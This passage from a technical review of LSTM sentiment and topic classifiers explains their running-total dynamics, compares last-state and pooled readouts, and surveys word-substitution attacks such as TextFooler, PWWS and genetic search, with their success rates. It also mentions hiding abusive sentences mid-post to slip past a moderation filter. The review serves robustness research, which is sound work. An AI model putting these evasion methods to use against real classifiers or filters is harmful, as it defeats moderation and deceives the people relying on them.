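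```
m ≈ m_0 + v(w_1) + v(w_2) + … + v(w_T)
```

A bag-of-words classifier computes exactly such a sum, with one weight per word, and ignores word order. If the LSTM mostly does the same thing, it should not be much more accurate, and it wasn't. The LSTM reached 95.05% accuracy on Yelp, compared with 93.37% for the bag of words, and 80.09% on the Treebank, compared with 79.74%. On IMDb the bag of words was more accurate, with 88.53% to the LSTM's 86.93%.

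The linear rule only roughly approximates the network, though. Its prediction of the next state was off by around 10% after a single word. These errors accumulated over many words, and a classifier built from the linear rule was much less accurate than the LSTM. A linear model trained from scratch was only about 3% worse than the LSTM, so Maheswaranathan and colleagues attribute the larger gap to the approximation rather than to a lack of expressive power in linear models. The running total explains in general how the network reaches its decisions, but it is too imprecise to give the exact margin of a particular review.

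The same arrangement appeared in nearly all combinations of architecture and dataset. The clearest exception was a vanilla network trained on Yelp, whose state oscillated.

### Negation, emphasis and position

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020) showed in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* that the gated networks do more than add up a separate contribution from each word. A pure sum would give "not bad" the same total in either order. When they shuffled the words of the Yelp test reviews, accuracy dropped by about 4%, to near the level of a bag of words. Most of their analysis concerns a GRU, but they repeated the main parts for an LSTM and found a very similar mechanism.

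They began with an artificial language in which they knew the right answer. It had five words worth between −2 and +2, an intensifier that doubled the value of the next word, and a negator that reversed the sign of the next four. The trained GRU again had a line of fixed points. Ordinary words moved the state along the line, but the intensifier and the negator moved it off the line. J_inp is different there, so the next word pushes the state by a different amount. The displacement lasted for one word after the intensifier and four after the negator, as the rules required.

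Nobody knows in advance which words in real reviews work this way, so Maheswaranathan and Sussillo measured how much each of the 10,000 most common words changed J_inp. The words with large effects included the expected "not", "never", "very" and "definitely", but also "two", "zero", "poisoning" and "worst". After "not" or "extremely", the state returned to the line over 5 to 10 words. During that time, "not" made positive words count for less and negative words count in the review's favour, relative to their usual contributions.

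Maheswaranathan and Sussillo confirmed that these sideways directions matter by removing, at every word, the part of the state that lay in them. The GRU still added up sentiment but no longer responded to negation or emphasis, and its accuracy fell by about as much as shuffling the words had lowered it. Removing randomly chosen directions made almost no difference.

Words near the beginning of a review also counted somewhat more because the GRU's starting state acted like a preceding "extremely". That state was learned, so a classifier that starts from zeros may not have this property. Words near the end counted somewhat more because a word's effect on the score is larger at first and takes about 50 words to settle to its lasting value. For the last 20 or so words, much of the temporary part is still there when the classifier reads the final state. Neither effect matters much for accuracy.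 Adding 50 padding tokens to every test review, which gives the temporary part time to decay, changed the outcome for the worse in only about 20 cases, or 0.05% of the test set.

To check that they had found most of what the network does, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo built these mechanisms into a bag-of-words model. Each modifier switched on extra word weights whose influence faded exponentially, and the beginning and end of the text had extra weights of their own. On ordinary Yelp reviews, these corrections for context raised accuracy from 93.57% to 95.63%, slightly above the LSTM's 95.05% and below the GRU's 95.84%. On IMDb, their LSTM was slightly more accurate than the extended model, at 91.59% compared with 90.75%.

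### More than two classes

With two classes, the network needs only one running total because the prediction depends on the difference between two scores. Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs*, extended the analysis to topics, star ratings and emotions. For N mutually exclusive topics, the network needs N − 1 totals, since adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the softmax output. The fixed points then form a simplex with N corners: a line segment for two classes, a triangle for three and a tetrahedron for four. In artificial data with up to ten classes, N − 1 dimensions accounted for more than 95% of the variance in the states.

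Networks trained on AG News, a collection of news articles, had the same structure in a less regular form. Each corner of the triangle corresponds to a topic, and a word like "football" moves the state towards the sports corner. In a regular triangle, the output vectors of the three classes are 120 degrees apart, so a push straight towards one corner lowers each of the other two scores by half as much as it raises that corner's score. The LSTM had two slow directions when trained on three topics and three when trained on four. Displacements in all other directions died out within a few tokens.

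The geometry also depends on how the classes are related. Networks that predicted one to five stars used only two dimensions, roughly one for how positive a word is and one for how strong it is. When a text can have several labels at once, raising one label's score doesn't lower the probability of another. Networks trained to tag two emotions independently kept a separate total for each, and their fixed points filled a square.

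Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2024), in *Interpretation of the Intent Detection Problem as Dynamics in a Low-dimensional Space*, found a different structure in small networks trained on SNIPS, a dataset of short voice-assistant requests with seven intents, such as playing music or asking about the weather. The final states formed seven clear clusters, one per intent, but the fixed points did not form a continuous surface. The four networks whose fixed points they list (two vanilla networks and two GRUs) had three to five separate stable points, with saddle points between them. A saddle point attracts states from most directions and repels them in at least one, so it lies on the boundary between regions where states move towards different stable points.

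A longer version of this work, *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo, 2026), adds ATIS, a set of flight enquiries in which one intent makes up almost 74% of the data. A GRU classified 93.7% of the test requests correctly. The common intents formed well-separated clusters, while most of the rare ones merged into one dense region. The network's F1 score (which combines precision and recall) was zero for the "meal" intent, which had six training examples. A network can therefore have high overall accuracy even when its state space barely separates some classes.

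### What a running total implies for edits

The sentiment and topic studies set out to explain ordinary predictions. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo mention adversarial input as one reason to understand networks, but neither they, the 2019 study, nor Aitken and colleagues tested adversarial attacks on their networks. What follows is therefore an inference from their results.

If the network adds up contributions along a line, replacing a word changes the total by the difference between the new word's contribution and the old one's. As in a cell whose forget gate stays at 1, nothing afterwards pulls the state back, so the effects of several replacements add up. Suppose a favourable review has a margin of 1.2, and someone replaces three words with synonyms that each cost 0.5. The contributions here are invented:

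| Replacement | Old contribution | New contribution | Margin afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | | | 1.2 |
| "superb" → "splendid" | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| "funny" → "humorous" | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| "dull" → "dreary" | −0.3 | −0.8 | −0.3 |

A reader would still call the review favourable, and the first two substitutes make positive contributions, but the prediction flips because every replacement lowers the total. The replacements don't have to be near the end of the review. If all three came 175 words before the end and the eigenvalue was 0.999, about 84% of their combined reduction of 1.5 would remain, and the margin would finish at about −0.06. The number of replacements needed in a real attack depends on real margins and contributions, which only attack experiments can supply.

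The network suppresses most disturbances, since most push the state off the line. Disturbances along the line persist, but the network can hardly do without that direction because it determines the label. Aitken and colleagues found indirect evidence for this when they trained networks to predict star ratings with increasingly strong penalties on large weights. The networks first lost the ability to use context. At higher penalties, the plane of fixed points collapsed to a line and then to a point, and accuracy dropped sharply each time. A network with a single fixed point forgets early evidence along with early edits, the same tradeoff as with low forget gates.

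Changing a word like "definitely" can alter the next several words' contributions to the sum as well as its own. An edit among the last 20 words may also have a larger effect than the same edit in the middle of the review. This is possible even though position has little effect on average accuracy, because an attacker can choose where to edit and pick reviews with small margins.

Shifts may not always add up so neatly. Aitken and colleagues could not tell whether their fixed points are exactly fixed or just very slow, and some parts of the triangle were slower than others. So there may be a weak pull in some places, although it would have little time to act within one document. The pull is stronger in the intent networks, so a shift that stays on the same side of a boundary should shrink if enough text follows, and one that crosses the boundary should grow. But the requests are short, and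 the published counts of stable points do not include an LSTM.

A more basic limitation is that the searches for fixed points started from states that ordinary texts produce. An attacker looks for unusual texts, and some of them may move the state into regions where the linear rule is off by much more than 10% per word. One could test this by attacking a network whose line of fixed points is known and measuring how far each replacement, made on its own, moves the state along that line. The sum of these shifts could then be compared with the shift produced by making all the replacements together.

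## Experiments comparing the last hidden state with pooling

A classifier that reads only the last hidden state can use a running total if the network carries it to the end of the text. Pooling relaxes that requirement because the output layer receives the states at every position. Experiments comparing the two methods have found large differences in how much a word's position matters.

### How pooling changes the training signal

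In the most detailed comparison, Maini and colleagues trained a BiLSTM with one layer and 256 hidden units on four datasets: IMDb and Yelp reviews (positive or negative), Yahoo! Answers posts (ten topics) and Amazon product reviews (20 product categories). They kept only texts of more than 100 words, and the average length per dataset ranged from 186 to 240 words. The baseline classified from the final forward and backward states. Other versions used mean, max or attention pooling, or a new variant, max-attention, which replaces the learned vector q of attention pooling with the text's own max-pooled vector. They averaged each accuracy over five random seeds.

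Let r be the vector that the output layer receives, and let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to r. For an LSTM that reads forwards, the gradient at word t is

```
last state:     ∂L/∂h_t = (∂h_T/∂h_t)ᵀ g
mean pooling:   ∂L/∂h_t = (1/T) [ g + Σ_{j>t} (∂h_j/∂h_t)ᵀ g ]
```

With the last-state readout, the gradient g has to travel back through every later word before it reaches word t. With mean pooling, word t receives 1/T of g directly. For a 240-word text, that factor of 1/240 is mild compared with exponential shrinkage over 240 words. With max pooling, each entry of g goes directly to the position that had the largest value for that entry. With attention pooling, the direct share is α_t, plus a further term because h_t also affects the weights.

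Maini and colleagues measured the size of the gradient ∂L/∂h_t at each position after training on the first 500 IMDb reviews. For the BiLSTM without pooling, it fell to the order of 10^−6 in the middle of the text with the forget gate's bias initially set to 1, as is usually recommended. With an ordinary initial bias near zero, the gradient in the middle was nearly 10^−15 times the gradient at the ends. In the pooled versions, the gradient was almost the same at every position.

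These figures are roughly what the starting values of the forget gates would produce on the direct path. The middle of a 100-word review is 50 steps from either end, and 0.73^50 is about 10^−7, while 0.5^50 is about 10^−15. (Longer reviews have much smaller gradients in the middle, so they add very little to the average.)

The gradient in the middle recovers slowly as the gates learn. When the training set had only 1,000 reviews, the BiLSTM reached almost 100% training accuracy by about the 200th batch, while the gradient in the middle was still around a thousandth of the gradient at the end. By then the network had almost no errors left to learn from, and it had learned mainly from the first and last few words. Its test accuracy was 64.7%, compared with 69.0% to 75.9% for the pooled versions. With 20,000 reviews, the gap nearly closed, with 88.7% for the BiLSTM and 88.6% to 90.3% for the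 pooled versions. Regularization, which discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely, raised all the accuracies by one or two points, but the BiLSTM still had the same problem after 50 epochs.

### A review surrounded by unrelated text

To test how well the networks could learn to skip irrelevant words, Maini and colleagues added random Wikipedia sentences to the training texts until two thirds of each text came from Wikipedia. The original text was at the start, in the middle or at the end. These are the accuracies in per cent for IMDb with 10,000 training reviews:

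| Readout | No added text | Review at the start | Review in the middle | Review at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final states | 86.6 | 84.5 | 50.3 | 85.9 |
| Mean pooling | 87.1 | 83.6 | 84.1 | 84.8 |
| Max pooling | 87.8 | 86.9 | 86.0 | 87.2 |
| Attention | 89.0 | 86.9 | 86.7 | 87.1 |
| Max-attention | 88.5 | 87.1 | 86.8 | 87.2 |

The BiLSTM without pooling did no better than guessing when the review was in the middle of the input, but it did slightly better than mean pooling when the review was at either end. It works at both ends because one of its two LSTMs finishes reading at each end.

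More training data did not help when the review was in the middle of the text. With 20,000 training reviews, the BiLSTM's accuracy was 50.1%, while the pooled versions reached 86.5% to 88.8%. The BiLSTM also stayed at or near chance on the other three datasets with 25,000 training texts.

This failure to learn doesn't prove that a last-state classifier is incapable of the task. An average IMDb review in this position has about 240 unrelated words on each side. If the forget gates start at 0.73, the direct path carries only about 10^−33 of the signal across 240 words, so training hardly gets started. A much higher starting forget-gate bias might have helped. Pretraining might have too, since it had made a last-state LSTM accurate on IMDb in Dai and Le's experiments. Maini and colleagues tested neither on this task. They also used one learning rate for all versions, although it had been the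 best for each version in a small manual search.

The BiLSTM did learn on short texts, which averaged about 30 words before the addition. When trained on 10,000 Amazon reviews in the middle position, it classified 37.9% correctly, compared with 46.5% to 49.7% for the pooled versions. With 25,000 reviews, it reached 51.5% and the pooled versions reached 54.8% to 55.8%.

A second experiment is closer to an attack, because the networks were trained on 10,000 ordinary reviews and the Wikipedia sentences appeared only in the test texts. Accuracy dropped considerably for the BiLSTM without pooling, most of all when there were unrelated sentences on both sides of the review. It also dropped considerably for mean pooling, but max pooling, attention and max-attention were much more resistant.

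Mean pooling is vulnerable here because it weights every position equally. If two thirds of the words come from Wikipedia, two thirds of the average comes from states at those words. With max pooling and attention, a few positions can have most of the influence. However, the added sentences were random, and an attacker who searched for sentences that cause errors might mislead any of these classifiers more often.

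### Which positions affect the prediction

Maini and colleagues also replaced each of a few consecutive words (five in long texts, three in short ones) with the unknown token and measured how much the log probability of the correct label changed. They repeated this along the whole text, scaled the results for each text by its largest change, and averaged over many texts.

In Yahoo posts of 400 to 500 words, the BiLSTM without pooling relied most on the words at both ends, while the pooled versions did not favor the ends. After training with the original text in the middle, the pooled networks responded most to the middle, and the BiLSTM without pooling did not respond to it. The BiLSTM without pooling still relied most on the ends in posts of 50 to 60 words.

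Low sensitivity can be a disadvantage. Maini and colleagues point out that someone could put abusive sentences in the middle of a long post and a BiLSTM moderation filter might not detect them. These sentences would change the correct label but not the prediction, the reverse of an adversarial edit.

### One loaded word at the end

In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, a short paper from the 2019 European Conference on Information Retrieval, Donnelly and Roegiest tested much smaller additions. They used a large multiplicative LSTM, a variant of the LSTM, which Radford and colleagues had trained on about 86 million Amazon reviews as a language model, a network that learns to predict how a text continues. Donnelly and Roegiest left this network unchanged and trained only a logistic regression classifier on top of it. The classifier received the final cell state (not the hidden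 state), the mean over all positions, or both vectors joined together.

The classifiers use the same underlying network and differ only in the readout. Maini and colleagues retrained the whole network with each readout, so their comparison combines the effect of the readout itself with its effect on training.

Donnelly and Roegiest then added "Wonderful" to the end of every test text, whatever its label, and in a separate test they added "Terrible". They did this for the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), IMDb and two other sets of short reviews. Accuracies are in per cent:

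| Test set | Features | No added word | "Wonderful" | "Terrible" | Contradicting word (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, one word | Final | 91.76 | 52.17 | 72.16 | 24–33 |
| | Mean | 88.03 | 89.13 | 89.02 | 78–90 |
| | Both | 91.76 | 53.93 | 73.31 | 27–35 |
| IMDb, one word | Final | 92.28 | 91.16 | 90.69 | 82–90 |
| | Mean | 92.82 | 92.87 | 92.91 | 86–93 |
| IMDb, ten words | Final | 92.28 | 50.30 | 53.17 | 3–11 |
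| | Mean | 92.82 | 89.73 | 92.68 | 82–90 |
| | Both | 93.86 | 61.25 | 81.29 | 43–49 |

The published accuracies understate the effect, because "Wonderful" can only help with a positive review, whereas an attacker would add the word that contradicts the label. The two published columns can be used to estimate the accuracy after such an attack. Each text received one word that agrees with its label and one that contradicts it, so the two published accuracies have the same sum as the accuracies with the agreeing and the contradicting word. The accuracy with the agreeing word is at most 100% and presumably at least the accuracy without any added word, which gives the ranges for the contradicting word in the last column. With the final state, accuracy would fall to between 24% and 33% on SST after one added word, and to between 3% and 11% on IMDb after ten.

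One contradicting word has little effect on the classifier's output for an IMDb review, which is about ten times as long as the short reviews. This suggests that the final state accumulates evidence over the text rather than reflecting only the last word, and that a long review has enough evidence to outweigh the contradicting word.

A classifier given both the final state and the mean was nearly as easy to mislead on SST as one given only the final state. The logistic regression was trained on ordinary reviews, where the final state predicts the label better, so training did not encourage it to rely on the mean.

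Mean pooling was more robust than the final state but less accurate on short texts when no word was added. Its accuracy was 3.7 points lower on SST, and 4.6 and 1.9 points lower on the other two sets of short reviews. On IMDb it was half a point higher.

These additions may not count as adversarial edits, because they may change the sentiment of the review. A short negative review that ends with "Wonderful" is mixed or sarcastic, and ten such words at the end of an IMDb review look like tampering. Donnelly and Roegiest did not ask human readers whether the label still applied. Still, accuracy of 52.17% on SST is hard to defend as a reasonable reading of mixed reviews, since it means that the classifier called nearly every text positive. The mean-pooled classifier, using states from the same network, labeled most of the same texts correctly.

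A more serious limitation is that this network had learned to predict text, not sentiment. More praise is likely to follow the word "Wonderful", and a language model's state should reflect that. An LSTM trained as a classifier may put less weight on the last word, although Maheswaranathan and Sussillo found that words near the end count somewhat more in such networks.

Mean pooling withstood loaded words but not Wikipedia sentences, largely because the sentences added much more text relative to the review. One word added to the end of a 20-word review contributes one of the 21 states in the average, and ten words added to the end of a 240-word review contribute ten of 250. The Wikipedia sentences made up as much as two thirds of the text.

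### Reading through the padding

A programming error can look like a weakness of the last hidden state. It occurs when the code adds padding to the end of shorter texts and reads the state after the padding. Even if the padding vectors are all zeros, the LSTM's gates still use their biases and the previous hidden state, so every padding step changes the memory.

Reddy and Reddy (2019), in *Effects of padding on LSTMs and CNNs*, measured how the position of padding affects accuracy. They trained a network with four LSTM layers of 100 units each on 126,288 tweets, labelled positive or negative, and padded every tweet to 93 tokens, the length of the longest. Test accuracy was 80.3% with the padding at the front and 50.1% with it at the end. For comparison, they trained a convolutional network (CNN), which detects patterns in short windows of text and carries no memory forward. Its accuracy was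 75.0% with padding at the front and 74.9% at the end.

Accuracy on the training tweets was also about 50%, so the LSTM had learned nothing. A 15-word tweet has 78 padding steps after it, and with forget gates at 0.9, the direct path carries about 0.03% of the signal back across them. The cause is therefore much the same as in the experiment with reviews in the middle of Wikipedia text. Reddy and Reddy report one result per setting, on one dataset, so the exact size of the drop may not be typical.

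Padding does less harm to a network that has already learned to retain its running total, as in Maheswaranathan and Sussillo's test with 50 padding tokens.

The fault is easy to overlook because the program runs without an error. In a forum post titled *Padding Pre Versus Post LSTM Performance*, one programmer described good results with padding at the front and "garbage" with padding at the end, and asked whether this was normal. The fault can also give the same review different scores in different batches if the amount of padding depends on the longest text in the batch.

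There are several remedies:

- Pack the texts with their true lengths, so that the LSTM stops at each text's last word.
- Run the LSTM over the padding but select the hidden state at the last real word.
- Use a mask, which copies the state unchanged across padding positions.
- Put the padding at the front. Machine Learning Mastery's *Data Preparation for Variable Length Input Sequences* notes that this is the default of the padding function in Keras, another widely used library.

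Padding at the front is enough only for an LSTM that reads forwards, because the backward LSTM in a BiLSTM would finish on the padding. Selecting the state at the last real word also works only for the forward LSTM. The classifier needs the backward LSTM's state at the first word, and by then that LSTM has already read the padding. Packing and masking work in both directions. Pooling should also exclude padding positions, whether it takes the average or the maximum.

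Padding may have affected the comparison between readouts. When Maini and colleagues trained the BiLSTM on 1,000 IMDb reviews with added Wikipedia text, its accuracy was 67.6% with the review at the start and 53.5% with the review at the end. They speculate that padding on the right contributed to this difference. With 10,000 reviews, the BiLSTM was instead slightly more accurate when the review was at the end.

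### Accuracy on ordinary text

Older comparisons on unedited text generally favour pooling, although few of them change only the readout. Johnson and Zhang (2016) argue in *Supervised and Semi-Supervised Text Categorization using LSTM for Region Embeddings* that pooling gives the LSTM an easier task. A last-state LSTM has to retain a relevant phrase until the end of the document, even if that is 10,000 words later. With pooling, it can record the phrase in the state at that point and then forget it.

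Johnson and Zhang's closest comparison used 25,000 Amazon reviews of electronics for training and as many for testing. The last-state LSTM misclassified 11.59% of the test reviews. Adding pooling reduced this to 10.90% and cut the training time per epoch to about a third, partly because the pooled version could train on segments of 100 words in parallel. Removing the embedding layer and feeding the word indices directly into the LSTM's weights helped more, reducing the error to 7.72%. On IMDb, they report an error of 8.14% for their full design and 13.50% for Dai and Le's last-state LSTM. Pooling can't account for all of that difference, because the full design also reads in both directions and has no embedding layer, input gates or output gates.

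The kind of pooling matters as well. Conneau, Kiela and colleagues (2017), in *Supervised Learning of Universal Sentence Representations from Natural Language Inference Data*, compared seven ways of turning a sentence into a vector. They trained the networks on pairs of sentences to decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Then they used the vectors for other tasks, such as classifying reviews and questions. Figures are accuracies in per cent, and the last column is an average weighted by the size of each task:

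| Network and readout | Sentence pairs | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, last state | 80.7 | 79.5 |
| Bidirectional GRU, last states | 80.9 | 82.9 |
| BiLSTM, mean pooling | 78.2 | 83.1 |
| BiLSTM, attention | 82.5 | 82.1 |
| BiLSTM, max pooling | 84.5 | 85.2 |

Max pooling was the most accurate in both columns. Mean pooling was less accurate than either last-state network on the sentence pairs but slightly more accurate than both on the other tasks. The table has no BiLSTM with a last-state readout, so the nearest comparison is with the GRU. *The RepEval 2017 Shared Task* (2017), which reports on a competition with the same kind of sentence-pair task, also found that BiLSTMs with max pooling or attention were popular and effective.

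The advantage of pooling seems to be specific to recurrent networks. Maini and colleagues briefly tested pretrained transformers, which directly connect every position to every other, and found that the choice of readout changed accuracy on IMDb by only about 0.2 points.

### Replacing a word without moving anything

The Wikipedia and "Wonderful" experiments leave all the original words unchanged, so they measure how a classifier handles the position and amount of text. A pooled classifier that does well on them may still be easy to mislead with a synonym. The unknown-token experiment replaced words in place, but the results for each text were scaled by that text's largest change. They therefore show which positions matter relative to others, not whether one classifier is more sensitive overall than another.

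A simple calculation suggests why pooling might not help much. Suppose the hidden state is a perfect running total of word contributions v(w_t). Averaging the states at all positions then gives

```
Σ_t v(w_t) × (T − t + 1)/T
```

With mean pooling, the first word has full weight because it affects all T hidden states, a word in the middle has about half that weight, and the last word has only 1/T. The network can even out these weights by forgetting faster, so that each word affects only the next few states. The flat importance curves that Maini and colleagues measured are consistent with this.

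In either case, the contributions still have to add up to the margin. Mean pooling divides both the effect of a replacement and the evidence from the other words by the length of the text, and training adjusts the output weights to compensate. Synonyms that together lower the score by more than the margin therefore still flip the prediction. Jia and colleagues used word replacements to reduce the accuracy of a BiLSTM with mean pooling to 6.9%.

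There is some evidence that sentence vectors hold more information about individual words with max pooling than with the last hidden state. In *What you can cram into a single vector*, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) trained BiLSTMs on various tasks, then trained small classifiers to recover simple facts from the sentence vectors. In one test, the classifier had to identify which of 1,000 words a sentence contained. When the BiLSTM had been trained on sentence pairs, accuracy was 87.3% with max pooling and 47.3% with the last state. The difference depended heavily on the training task. After training on translation into French, accuracy was 58.3% with max pooling and 55.6% with the last state. After training to reproduce the input, the last state did better, at 23.3% against 17.5%.

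In another test, closer to a small edit, Conneau and colleagues replaced a random noun or verb in half of the sentences. The task was to tell whether a sentence had been changed, so guessing gives 50%. Across all the training tasks, accuracy was between 49.6% and 55.6% with the last state and between 62.1% and 73.6% with max pooling. The comparison may be unfair to the last state because, if their description is taken literally, they used both LSTMs' states at the final word, where the backward LSTM has read only one word. The replacements also changed the meaning, which a good synonym would not do.

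A vector that reveals replaced words more clearly could make a classifier either more or less robust. It might help the output layer classify "splendid" as praise, or it might pass on more of the difference between "splendid" and "superb". The effect probably also depends on which word changes. Conneau and colleagues counted how often max pooling took its values from each position, and found that in a trained network most of them come from the words that carry the sentence's meaning. Replacing one of those words can change many entries of the pooled vector, but the vector may stay the same if the replaced word supplied no maximum.

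## Attacks that replace words

An attacker who replaces words to reverse a prediction must choose which words to change and what to put in their place. Even the nine-token example review had 59,049 permissible versions, and a full-length review has far too many to try. Published attacks on research classifiers narrow the search in two main ways. A gradient attack uses the model's derivatives to estimate which replacement will do the most to reverse the prediction. A query attack uses the model's scores for a series of edited texts and needs no access to its weights.

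### Gradient attacks

Gradient attacks use the linear estimate described earlier, which multiplies the margin's gradient at a word by the change in that word's embedding. After a single backward pass, scoring each candidate word requires only one multiplication of two vectors. Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018) point out in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* that under this estimate, each position's contribution doesn't depend on changes elsewhere in the text. An attacker who may change five words can therefore choose the five positions with the largest contributions.

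In 2016, Papernot and colleagues tested a word-replacement attack on an LSTM with mean pooling, trained on about 2,000 film reviews. The attack picks a word in the review and searches a 10,000-word dictionary for the replacement whose embedding differs from the original in the most harmful direction. It repeats this at other positions until the prediction changes. It compares directions using only the sign of each of the 128 entries. This measure is crude because it can favor a word with many small harmful differences over one with a single large difference that would lower the margin more.

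The attack raised the error rate on the training reviews to 100%. It changed an average of 9.18 words per review, and the reviews averaged 71.06 words.

There are two reasons to be cautious about that figure. First, the classifier fitted the training reviews perfectly but got only 78.21% of 500 test reviews right, so much of what it had learned was probably specific to a small training set. Second, the search had no constraint on meaning. In the published example, a negative review that began "I wouldn't rent this one" became "Excellent wouldn't rent this one". A reader can still guess that the reviewer disliked the film, but the sentence no longer makes sense. If an attack puts nine strongly positive words into a 71-word negative review, the correct label may no longer be negative.

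The gradient's linear estimate is much less useful when replacements must be near-synonyms. Lei and colleagues compared three search methods for attacking a convolutional network on Yelp reviews. Each method chose from the same candidate words and could replace at most 20% of the words in a review. The gradient estimate alone changed 9.1% of the predictions, while a greedy search that tested each replacement on the model changed 45.0%. They attribute the gradient method's poor result to the fact that synonyms' embeddings can be quite far apart, while a derivative describes only the immediate neighbourhood of the old word. The saturated forget gate discussed earlier causes a similar problem in an LSTM.

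Their own method combines the two approaches. It uses the size of the gradient to pick the five most sensitive words, tests combinations of replacements for them on the model, keeps the best combination and starts again. This changed 55.9% of the predictions in about a quarter of the time the greedy search needed. Part of the advantage may be specific to their setup, because they left some random dropout on during the attack, and the resulting noise can hide the effect of one replacement more easily than that of five. Still, gradients seem better at finding the sensitive positions than at choosing the new words.

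### Query attacks

TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2020), is a typical query attack. It goes through the following steps:

1. Remove each word in turn and record how far the score of the correct class falls.
2. Start with the word whose removal matters most, and list up to 50 candidate synonyms.
3. Discard candidates that have a different part of speech or make the text too dissimilar from the original, according to a sentence-similarity model.
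4. If any remaining candidate changes the prediction, use the one that keeps the text most similar and stop. Otherwise, use the one that lowers the score most and go on to the next word.

The example review has nine tokens, five of which can be replaced, with eight substitutes each, so this takes at most 9 + 5 × 8 = 49 edited texts instead of 59,049.

The candidate replacements come from word vectors. Ordinary embeddings are unsuitable because they place words that occur in similar contexts close together, including opposites such as "good" and "bad". TextFooler therefore uses "counter-fitted" vectors, which earlier researchers had adjusted to bring synonyms together and push antonyms apart.

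In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019) describe PWWS, an attack that takes candidate replacements from WordNet, a hand-built dictionary of synonyms. PWWS ranks each position by combining two measures of how much the probability of the correct class falls, first when the unknown token replaces the word and then when the best available synonym does. The second measure matters because a word can be very important to the prediction but have no synonym that lowers this probability.

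The 2018 attack by Alzantot and colleagues uses a genetic algorithm instead of a fixed ranking. It keeps a population of edited texts, combines pairs of the more successful ones, and replaces more words at random positions. A language model filters out candidate words that fit badly with the surrounding text. The attack may change at most 20% of the words in a review.

All three were tested on LSTMs. Accuracies and shares of changed words are in per cent, and the figure marked with an asterisk is calculated from the attack success rate:

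| Attack | Texts | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic (2018) | IMDb | 90 | 3* | 14.7 |
| PWWS (2019) | IMDb | 84.9 | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| PWWS (2019) | Yahoo! Answers | 92.0 | 53.0 | 35.1 |
| TextFooler (2020) | IMDb | 89.8 | 0.3 | 5.1 |
| TextFooler (2020) | Yelp | 96.0 | 2.1 | 10.6 |
| TextFooler (2020) | Single sentences from film reviews | 80.7 | 3.1 | 14.9 |
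| TextFooler (2020) | AG News | 91.3 | 3.8 | 18.6 |

The genetic attack succeeded on 97% of the IMDb reviews that the LSTM had classified correctly. TextFooler and PWWS needed to change only a small share of the words in IMDb reviews, although 5% of a 241-word review is about twelve words. The exception in the table is PWWS on Yahoo! Answers, where the LSTM kept more than half of its accuracy even though the attack changed over a third of the words. This may be because the classifier there has to choose between ten topics, and topic words such as "football" have few synonyms that point to another topic. The experiment does not isolate this cause.

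One might suspect that any text with a tenth of its words replaced would confuse a classifier. Kuleshov, Nikishin and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces*, included a control for this. They attacked an LSTM on three datasets and also tested it on randomly perturbed texts:

| Texts | Unedited | Random changes | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
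| Yelp reviews | 94.7 | 94.5 | 33.2 |
| Spam and ordinary email | 99.1 | 98.6 | 39.8 |
| Fake and real news | 93.1 | 94.6 | 30.0 |

The random changes made almost no difference, and the attack changed about 10% of the words on average, so the damage comes from choosing replacements that all push the score the same way. This is consistent with Goodfellow and colleagues' argument about many small coordinated changes. It also makes these accuracies a poor measure of how an LSTM copes with ordinary variation in wording.

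### Results from 2026

Researchers still test attacks on LSTM classifiers. *Textual Adversarial Example Generation Using Bigram Unigram-Semantic Preservation Optimization Algorithm* (Noor Azmi and Mohamed Hanum, 2026) describes a web-based tool that attacks an LSTM classifier of IMDb reviews. The tool takes candidate replacement words from two dictionaries and uses a word ranking taken from PWWS.

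Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026), in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, compared three attacks on the pretrained LSTM that comes with TextAttack, a software library for attacks on language models. BAE uses BERT, a pretrained transformer, to find words that would fit in place of the original. A2T ranks words by gradient and takes candidates from counter-fitted vectors. GAversary, their own genetic algorithm, looks for words that fit with the four words on each side, and has no constraint on part of speech or on similarity to the original text.

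| Attack | Film sentences: accuracy | Film sentences: words changed | AG News: accuracy | AG News: words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.9 | | 91.6 | |
| BAE | 25.0 | 11.8 | 73.5 | 6.7 |
| A2T | 38.6 | 11.4 | 77.5 | 7.6 |
| GAversary | 7.0 | 20.4 | 62.1 | 12.7 |

The film sentences average only 20 words, so BAE changed two or three words in each and GAversary about four.

On AG News, A2T succeeded on only about 15% of the articles that the TextAttack LSTM had classified correctly, while TextFooler reduced a similar LSTM's accuracy from 91.3% to 3.8%. The two classifiers have much the same design and start from nearly the same accuracy, so most of this gap must come from differences in how long the attacks search, how many words they may change, and which words count as synonyms. An LSTM's robust accuracy on AG News could therefore be almost anything between 4% and 78%, depending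 on the attack.

### Why greedy search is often enough

These simple searches succeed more often than one might expect. Lei and colleagues show that the general problem of finding the best set of replacements is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. A greedy search makes the most harmful replacement available at each step, so it could in principle get stuck with early choices that turn out to be poor.

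A search for word replacements cannot get stuck on a classifier that keeps a perfect running total, because the effect of each replacement does not depend on the others. The trained networks described earlier approximate such a total, which probably explains much of the search's success.

Lei and colleagues prove something for a less restrictive case. Let S be the set of positions that the attacker may change, and let f(S) be the highest score that the attacker can give the wrong label by changing only those positions. A larger set never gives a lower score, because the attacker can always leave the additional words alone. The function f is submodular if it has diminishing returns:

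```
f(X ∪ {i}) − f(X)  ≥  f(Y ∪ {i}) − f(Y)    whenever X ⊆ Y and i is not in Y
```

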